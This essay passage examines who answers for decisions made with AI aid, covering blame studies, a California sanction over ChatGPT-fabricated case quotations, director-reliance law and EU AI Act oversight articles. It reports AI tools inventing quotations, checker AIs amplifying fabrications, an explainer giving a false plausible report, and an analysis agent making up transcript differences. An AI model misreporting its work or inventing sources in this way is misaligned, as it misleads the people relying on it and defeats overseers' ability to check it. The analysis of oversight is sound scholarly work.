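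Aiming for a high share would be a mistake, since a hospital could raise it by buying a worse aid. Douer and Meyer accept that keeping people involved may sometimes mean giving up some of a system's performance. For oversight, a more useful measure is the proportion of the aid's mistakes that the doctor corrects, which Shi and colleagues measured for their raters. A doctor who agrees 95% of the time with an aid that is right 95% of the time may be catching all of its errors or none of them. The hospital can find out by including letters whose correct answers it already knows.

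### Whom observers blame

When something goes wrong, observers don't calculate each party's share of responsibility. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) studied how people assign responsibility for bail decisions, which determine whether a defendant can go free before trial. It reports two surveys of 200 people each, both using cases based on real defendants in Florida. One survey compared an AI adviser with a human adviser, and the other compared an AI decision-maker with a human one.

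Respondents blamed the AI about as much as a human in the same role, and were as ready to say that it should compensate people who had been harmed. But they were more inclined to say of a human than of an AI that it was their task to protect the defendant's rights, or that they had the authority and skill to do so. Respondents expected both human and AI advisers and decision-makers to justify themselves.

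The more recent finding that people shift responsibility from an AI onto its human teammate need not contradict this. Lima and colleagues put an AI and a human in the same role, whereas the later experiments had them act together, so observers could choose which one to hold responsible. The doctor's case is more like the later experiments, since the family could blame either her or the explainer.

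Douer and Meyer's students made some allowance for a person in her position. They rated how responsible someone else would remain when using each system, and the average was 5.9 out of 7 for the weaker one. For the accurate one, it was 5.0 among students with the easier task and 4.3 among those with the harder task. All three averages are above the middle of the scale, so the students still held the person largely responsible. Unlike a grieving family, though, the students had used the systems themselves.

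An explanation could make the doctor look even more blameworthy. If the explainer had given only a verdict, she could say that nobody had told her why the model ranked letters as it did. But once she has received a page of reasons, people may assume that she understood the model and could have objected. The false report about symptoms would then count against her, even though it misled her.

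## A lawyer who had AI tools check a brief written with ChatGPT

Courts have rules for deciding when a professional must answer for work she did not check, and lawyers who use AI have tested those rules. In the California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a lawyer ran his briefs through several AI tools to look for errors, filed them without reading them, and then had to explain why they were full of false quotations.

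Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent, sued the owners of an office building and an event space over wages and commissions. She lost without a trial and appealed. The three judges found the appeal unremarkable in most respects and published their opinion only because of what was in her lawyer's briefs.

### How the lawyer wrote and checked the briefs

Amir Mostafavi, Noland's lawyer, told the judges that he wrote the first drafts himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and ran the results through other AI platforms. James Mixon, a managing attorney at the same court, writes in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* that these were Claude, Gemini and Grok.

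In the opening brief, 21 of the 23 quotations from cases were fabricated, and the reply brief contained many more fabrications. Most of the cases existed, but the quoted words did not appear in them. Many of the cases did not support the points Mostafavi cited them for, and a few did not exist.

One of the false quotations directly supported Noland's argument that the trial court should not have considered the owners' second request for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. A judge had refused their first request because it came too close to the hearing. The quotation, attributed to a 2011 case, *Schimmel v. Levin*, stated that the ban on repeated requests applies even when a judge refused the first on procedural grounds. The real *Schimmel* does not mention summary judgment, and California's Supreme Court had decided in 2005 that trial judges may reconsider such matters.

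The judges cited another court's remark that AI tools are more likely to invent cases when few or no real ones clearly support what the user wants. If so, a lawyer is most likely to get invented cases for his weakest arguments, where he most needs to know that real support is lacking.

Mostafavi said he had not known that generative AI often makes up legal sources. He accepted responsibility and called his reliance on AI "inexcusable", but he claimed that most of his citations were accurate and asked to correct the briefs instead of paying a penalty. The judges refused. They ordered him to pay the court $10,000 and give his client a copy of the opinion, and they had another copy sent to the State Bar. They called the sum conservative because he had expressed remorse and they believed he had not meant to deceive anyone.

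The court awarded the owners' lawyers nothing, partly because they had not alerted it to the false quotations. The judges found the problem by looking up the cases, and the owners' lawyers seem to have learned of it only when the judges raised it.

### Why ignorance did not excuse him

The judges held that lawyers cannot delegate to AI their fundamental duty to read the cases they cite. The duty is older than AI, and a lawyer must also check a brief that a law clerk, an intern or another lawyer has prepared for him.

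The judges could sanction Mostafavi without showing that he knew about the fabrications, because an appeal is frivolous in California if someone brings it for an improper motive or if it indisputably has no merit. His ignorance did affect how much he paid.

The judges also thought he should have known about AI fabrications, which courts and newspapers had discussed for years. In November 2023, the State Bar of California had told lawyers to critically review, validate and correct generative AI output. Notes to the state's professional rules also require lawyers to keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. Some courts have punished lawyers more severely. The judges cited *Johnson v. Dunn*, in which a federal court in Alabama publicly reprimanded lawyers in July 2025 for fabricated citations, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

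Neil Levy's standard for blaming people for their ignorance might be more lenient, since perhaps it never occurred to Mostafavi that ChatGPT could invent a quotation. But he didn't need to know anything about AI to realise that he had not read the cases.

### Responsible without understanding

Mostafavi did not understand what he filed, but he was still responsible for it. This is consistent with the tracing condition, which requires only that someone be in a position to understand. He was trained to read cases and could have looked up the ones in his brief. He also knew that a lawyer answers to the court for his briefs. His responsibility came from his duty to read the cases and his earlier choice to rely on the tools instead, not from anything the tools had taught him.

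Suppose the tools had worked and all 23 quotations had been genuine. Mostafavi would have believed, correctly, that the cases supported him. But if a judge had asked him how the facts of *Schimmel* differed from Noland's, he could not have answered without having read the case. He would still have broken the court's rule that a lawyer must personally read and verify every citation, though probably nobody would have noticed. So even a successful AI check would not have given him an understanding of the cases or fulfilled his duty.

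Mixon concludes that "AI cannot verify AI" and writes that the four platforms amplified one another's fabrications. It is unclear whether the checkers missed the false quotations, approved them or added some of their own. The conclusion is also too broad, because a program that searched for each quotation in a case database would probably have caught nearly all the false ones. A chatbot that answers from memory is a much weaker check, because it may accept the same inventions as real. Mostafavi needed a person or a program to compare the briefs with the cases, which his opponents had not done either.

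### Directors who rely on experts

Noland relied on Mostafavi's expertise, so Mostafavi could not delegate the reading. Company directors are often in Noland's position. They must decide on accounts, mergers and legal risks that they cannot fully assess themselves, and the law allows them to rely on people who can.

*Board Oversight of AI* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) explains that under section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or experts. The company must have selected the experts with reasonable care, and the directors must reasonably believe that the subject is within the experts' competence. *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives examples such as investment banks that advise on transactions and accounting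 firms that review financial statements, whose audits a director does not have to be able to repeat.

The doctor resembles these directors more than she resembles Mostafavi, because she is an expert on patients but not on neural networks. The Delaware rule does not cover her, but if the law treated an AI explainer as an expert for directors, a hospital could argue that its doctors deserve similar protection.

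Whether the law would do so is unsettled. California has a comparable rule, but according to an article on JD Supra, a legal news site, it covers only reports from certain people, including officers, employees, lawyers, accountants and other "persons" with professional or expert competence. An AI system does not obviously count as any of these. Business Law Today describes a venture capital firm that claimed in 2014 to have appointed a program called Vital to its board. Delaware would not allow this, because directors there must be natural persons. On this view, boards may consult AI but should not rely on it alone.

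Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, reported in May that no Delaware court had yet decided a claim that directors failed to oversee the risks of AI. Such claims concern a board's duty to monitor the company, not its right to rely on experts, but the two are connected when AI does the monitoring.

In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that directors need not understand the internal mechanics of a machine-learning model, but must make a good-faith effort to validate and supervise it. Delaware protects reliance that is "systematic and informed", and a board that hands its oversight to an AI system and never reconsiders may get little protection. *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box* raises the harsher possibility that a court could conclude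 a company has no adequate reporting system if its managers and directors can no longer understand how a model works or why it makes the decisions they carry out.

The two positions may differ less in practice than in principle. A board can supervise a fraud detector it does not understand by checking its alerts against cases investigators later confirmed. But where nobody can check the results, Matera's standard is also hard to meet.

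Matera also points out that if an AI system decides which warnings reach the board, a fault in the system may shield directors from liability. Directors are liable for failed oversight only if they acted in bad faith, for example by consciously ignoring a warning, and they cannot ignore one they never received. Matera answers that they must also respond to signs that the system itself is failing, such as a drop in alerts or a conflict between its reports and whistleblower complaints. The doctor likewise has a reason to doubt the explainer if family doctors keep complaining that urgent patients are waiting while it reports no problem.

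### The German plausibility check

German courts have addressed the content of expert advice more directly. In a line of decisions named after the Ision case, the Federal Court of Justice allowed company boards to rely on carefully chosen outside advisers, but required the boards to check the advice for plausibility. *KI in der Leitungsentscheidung des Vorstands der Aktiengesellschaft* (Langenbucher, 2023) considers how this would apply when German boards use AI in their decisions.

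She thinks the case for a check is even stronger with AI. The boards in the Ision cases lacked the expertise to judge a question themselves, whereas a board that consults AI is often trying to improve a decision that is its own job to make. Such a board does not have to retrace the calculations or inspect the code, but it should look for places where AI's known weaknesses could have affected the answer and use human strengths to make up for them.

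One of her examples is a bank that uses AI to predict the effects of closing branches. If the AI learned only from past closures in one German state, its predictions may be poor elsewhere. Directors who know nothing about neural networks can still ask where the data came from. They also cannot defend themselves by citing a single AI answer unless the AI would give a similar one again. A doctor who relied on one description from a verbalizer could fail this test, because the verbalizer may describe the same activation differently next time.

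A plausibility check is risky if it means asking whether advice sounds right. Langenbucher mentions Kreditech, a German lender whose AI found that an unusual font on an applicant's computer was an important sign of credit risk. This sounds absurd, but an online casino later turned out to use the font. The report that the hospital's model ranks letters by symptoms sounds sensible but was false. A doctor who went by how things sounded would have accepted that report and rejected the real pattern Kreditech found. Looking for likely weaknesses is better, because it might have led her to ask whether anyone had tested the report on unusual letters.

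Langenbucher also gives understanding a different role than the tracing condition does. German law forbids boards to delegate their core decisions, and she thinks the rule exists mainly so that someone identifiable takes the blame if things go wrong. She concludes that directors need not learn to read the code and the AI need not always be explainable, but directors must take responsibility for working with it carefully. Other scholars, including Dubovitskaya and Buchholz, think a board avoids unlawful delegation only if it uses explainable AI.

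On Langenbucher's view, responsibility comes with the office, and understanding is one of several ways to carry it out. This may suit a company's owners, who want to know whom to hold to account, but it does less for a patient's family, who want to know why the patient waited. Langenbucher warns that reserving the final decision for humans may achieve little, because the more clearly the AI's preparation settles the matter, the more the board merely goes along with it. She also rejects an "AI judgment rule" that would give directors special protection from errors that no one could have detected.

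### When the overseer has no case to read

Someone who oversees a frontier model can follow the lawyer's rule for part of her work. If an explainer quotes a transcript, she can open it and look for the passage. One of METR's analysis agents made up differences between two sets of transcripts, which is much like inventing a quotation from a case. She cannot read every transcript, but she can read the passages her approval depends on, just as Mostafavi had to read the cases he cited and not all of California's case law.

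She has no such text for checking a claim that the model privately suspects it is being tested. The evidence is in the activations, which nobody can read without tools. If she asks a second explainer to check the first, she is doing roughly what Mostafavi did, but he could have looked up the case. It would be unfair to blame her for not reading the activations herself.

An overseer who cannot check a claim about a model's motives can still decide how much to rely on it. A lawyer should not cite a case she cannot get hold of, even if an AI assistant gives a confident summary of it. Likewise, the overseer could leave the claim out of her reasons for approval, or include it and state that nobody has verified it. If the remaining reasons are not enough, she can refuse to approve the model. This standard is demanding, and a company under pressure to release a model will not like it, but it is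 no stricter than what the court expects of any lawyer.

The alternative is to treat her like a director and protect her if she chose the explainer carefully, knew its error rate and responded to signs of trouble. That would be fairer to her. But protecting directors who rely on an auditor is acceptable partly because someone at the audit firm normally understands the accounts and can answer for the audit. When an overseer relies on an explainer, there may be no such person. Protecting her could then leave a responsibility gap, unless the law also required somebody to test the explainer and answer for its reports.

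## Article 14 of the EU AI Act and the overseer's interpretation tools

Delaware and German company law let directors rely on experts without specifying how much the directors must understand. The EU's AI Act is more specific about people who oversee AI. It places duties on the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and on the deployer, which uses it. The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, such as software for hiring, credit checks and policing, and AI in some medical devices. If the hospital's model is high-risk because it counts as a medical device, its supplier is the provider, the hospital is the deployer, and the doctor is a likely choice of overseer.

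Article 14, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build in safeguards, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both, and the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The article does not cover the doctor's original approval, which she gave before the model sorted its first letter. It would cover her if the hospital also asked her to oversee the model in daily use.

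### What an overseer must be able to do

The provider must enable overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". One is to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and monitor it for faults. This is close to part (a) of the tracing condition, and neither rule requires the doctor to know how a neural network computes its answers. The low ranking of short letters is a relevant limitation, but the doctor depends on the provider to tell her about it. Under Article 13, set out on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the provider's instructions must include the system's accuracy and any "known or foreseeable" circumstance that may endanger health. If the provider never tested a short letter, the dispute would be over whether it should have foreseen the problem.

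The doctor must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. This is a modest requirement, because awareness does not always prevent over-reliance. The raters in Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment over-relied on their assistant despite a warning. The doctor could remember a similar warning from a training course and still accept the next false report.

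AI explainers are relevant to Article 14 because the overseer must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, taking into account, for example, the available "interpretation tools and methods". Article 13 requires the provider to describe the technical measures that help deployers interpret the output. The provider must also report the system's accuracy, but Article 13 does not separately require it to report how often an interpretation tool is wrong.

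The remaining points give her power over the system. She must be able to decide against using the model in a particular case, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. For the hospital's model, a safe state presumably means that people go back to sorting the letters, so the hospital needs staff with time to do it. These powers are little use if the doctor sees no reason to use them. After reading the false report, she would assume that a letter near the bottom of the list described mild symptoms, and she might never open it.

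When software identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. No similar rule applies to the hospital. Even if one did, two doctors who both consulted the same explainer would hardly be checking separately.

### The hospital's duties and the new dates

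Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them (European Commission, *Article 26*). The hospital must also monitor the model. If it has reason to think that using the model as instructed may create a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. Repeated complaints from family doctors could be such a reason.

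The hospital must keep the model's automatic logs, as far as it controls them, for an appropriate period of at least six months. If a family asks about the ranking a year later, the record may no longer exist.

These rules do not apply yet. The first of them were due to take effect for high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards and national arrangements for enforcing the Act were late. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. These dates will not move again automatically if the standards are late.

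A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, though a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities. If a private hospital bought its model in 2027 and the supplier never significantly changed its design, the doctor might never become an overseer under Article 14.

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 or 26, but providers and deployers must now support their staff's AI literacy without having to guarantee any particular level of it. The overseer must still be competent, but the colleagues who act on the rankings may know very little about the model. The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit several of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, for products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. This could affect medical devices, among other products, and the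 Commission has until August 2027 to specify the cases.

### Guidelines and standards

The Act does not define "properly understand", so guidance will matter a great deal. In May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems, but they cover only which systems are high-risk. Guidance on how to comply will follow (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has its own guideline on Article 14.

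A draft European standard on human oversight is more detailed. DIN, Germany's standards body, published it in August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* and set 7 October as the deadline for comments. The draft distinguishes between reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. It has a clause on testing for automation bias, which goes further than the awareness that Article 14 requires, and another on helping people interpret outputs. It has no separate clause on testing the interpretation tools, although their error rates would help the doctor more than another warning about bias.

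The international standards organisations ISO and IEC have also drafted guidance on human oversight, which was open for comment until February 2026, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025).

### Whose interpretation the law has in mind

In Article 14, people do the understanding and interpreting, and they take the tools into account. This is closer to Rupert's embedded cognition than to Clark and Chalmers's extended mind, though the drafters were probably not taking sides in a debate about the mind. The text also does not require the overseer to manage without her tools. If the doctor could explain the rankings and predict new ones only with the explainer open, she would probably satisfy the wording, just as Barbara understands Dutch roll with pen and paper.

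A false explanation would not satisfy Article 14. The overseer has to be able to understand the system "properly" and interpret its output "correctly", and a doctor who sincerely repeats a false report does neither. But the provider only has to enable that understanding. If it supplied accurate information that the overseer never read, it could have complied even though nobody understood the model. Like the tracing condition, Article 14 concerns what people are in a position to understand.

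Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires anyone at the hospital to understand the explainer, so the rules that apply to it depend largely on who supplied it. If the provider built it into the model, it is arguably part of the high-risk system. If so, the doctor must be able to understand the explainer's weaknesses along with the system's other limitations, and must be careful not to over-rely on its reports or any other output of the system. If the provider got the explainer from another company, Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs.

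The doctor has less protection if the hospital bought the explainer separately. Article 14's point about automation bias covers the output of the high-risk system, here the ranking, but not another system's report about it. Read literally, a doctor who was wary of the model but believed everything the explainer wrote about it would satisfy Article 14. The hospital's duty to appoint competent people could fill this gap, since someone who has no idea when an explainer is likely to be wrong is not competent to use it to oversee a model.

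The explainer might also be a high-risk system, depending on its purpose. It would then need an overseer who could understand its limitations, perhaps with the help of another explainer. The regress that arises for the doctor would then arise in law too, and the law would have to stop it by accepting tests of the explainer in place of an explanation of how it works.

### Independent review in American law

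In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device, and so from the Food and Drug Administration's rules for devices. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

In the EU, software is still regulated even if its users can check its output. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, under the Commission's draft guidelines human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, and a high-risk system needs human oversight to comply. The American rule gives companies a stronger incentive to let clinicians see the basis of a recommendation, but also an incentive to exaggerate how much clinicians can see.

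An AI explainer fits the American condition badly. Software that recommends a drug can display the test results and treatment guideline behind its advice, and a doctor can follow the reasoning using her own knowledge. But the hospital's model ranks letters by calculations in a neural network, and an explainer's report is only a claim about those calculations. A doctor who finds the report medically sensible has reviewed a possible argument for the ranking, but the model may have reached it another way.

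She could instead read the letter and judge its urgency herself. She would then have her own basis for the decision and would not need to know the model's. But if she did this for every letter, the hospital would hardly need the model.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Rules like these need a justification, since a hospital could reduce many risks just by testing its software better. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this reliably only if she meets four conditions:

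- **Causal power.** She can change what the system does or what results from it. A stop button that doesn't work is not enough, and neither is a right to object if everyone ignores her objections.
- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it.
- **Self-control.** She can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes being able to keep her attention on the task.
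- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions. Most of Article 14 fits this account. The powers to override and stop the system provide causal power, and understanding the system and interpreting its output provide epistemic access. The article has no equivalent of fitting intentions, perhaps because a law can require training more easily than good will.

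An explainer mainly affects epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues do not require perfect knowledge, so a true and well-supported report that the model ranks short letters low would probably be enough. The doctor would know about the danger and could have someone read the short letters first, even if she did not know why the model ranked them low. The false report is not enough because it leaves her unaware of the danger.

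Explainers can also weaken self-control. Sterz and colleagues note that overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles might be so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. A doctor who received a reassuring summary every week could lose concentration in the same way and skim an important one.

Suppose the doctor wants her patients to be safe and has done everything the hospital asked, but the explainer has misled her. If Sterz and colleagues are right, she lacks epistemic access, so her oversight is not effective, and since her intentions are good, she is not morally responsible either. The hospital would then have no working safeguard and no one who could fairly take the blame.

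The equation works less well for negligence. Suppose the hospital had told the doctor to try ten letters of her own each month and she never did. Her oversight was ineffective although she wanted patients to be safe, so the equation implies that she was not responsible. Most people would hold her responsible, as they would the drunk driver. The equation seems right only for what a person knowingly does at the time.

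Critics of human oversight doubt that people can oversee AI systems at all. Sterz and colleagues discuss Ben Green, who examined 41 policy documents and called for evidence that people can oversee a system before the law relies on them to do so. A hospital could get such evidence by planting a fault in a test copy of its model and checking whether a doctor finds it with the explainer's help.

### Explanations that give reasons

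Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that closing a responsibility gap often requires a human who is directly responsible for each decision. She can be responsible only if she has an explanation of the system's recommendation, so knowing about a danger is not enough. They consider explanations that give reasons the most suitable kind.

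Baum and colleagues point out that a person can be responsible for an action under one description but not under another. Herbert, who followed a biased hiring tool, may be responsible for rejecting April's application but not for discriminating against her. The doctor is responsible for approving a model that ranks letters, but perhaps not for approving one that ranks them by length. That is a better defence than saying she did not understand the model, because it identifies exactly what she did not know.

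Baum and colleagues give three reasons why it isn't enough to hold the makers of the tool responsible instead of Herbert. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen the discrimination. If only the makers were responsible, the companies that used the tool would have little incentive to use it carefully. Finally, Baum and colleagues think it matters for justice to April that someone can answer for the decision.

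Reasons are most useful when a person disagrees with a system. A recommendation may be the best one given the system's information but terrible given something the person knows. She can discover this only if she knows what the system relied on. For example, the doctor may know that one of her colleagues writes two lines about every patient, even in an emergency. If the explainer shows that this colleague's letter ranked low because it was short, she can move the patient up. If it gives mild symptoms as the reason, what she knows about her colleague does not help.

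But the model's ranking may not rest on anything a doctor would recognise as a reason. A faithful explanation that mentioned letter length would give the doctor a reason to overrule the ranking, but no medical reason to accept it. If developers trained an explainer to offer good medical reasons, it could learn to produce the false report about symptoms, because that sounds like a good medical reason. So explainers should give faithful explanations first, and reasons only where the model has them. Baum and colleagues themselves ask whether reason explanations can be made to fit AI systems.

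They also differ from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who think a system can meet the tracking and tracing conditions without being explainable. Joshua Brand, a researcher at Télécom Paris, calls explainable AI "a necessary input to meaningful human control" because it lets people justify what they do. This seems too strong, since a doctor who had tried enough of her own letters on the model could justify overruling it without an explainer.

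Suppose an explainer with an excellent record warned the doctor not to trust the ranking of a certain letter, but gave no reason. Sterz and colleagues could accept this as epistemic access, because she would know about a risk and could reduce it by reading the letter. Baum and colleagues would say she still lacks the explanation she needs to be responsible for a decision based on the ranking. Article 14 does not settle the question, because the warning would help her decide when to override the model but not help her interpret its output.
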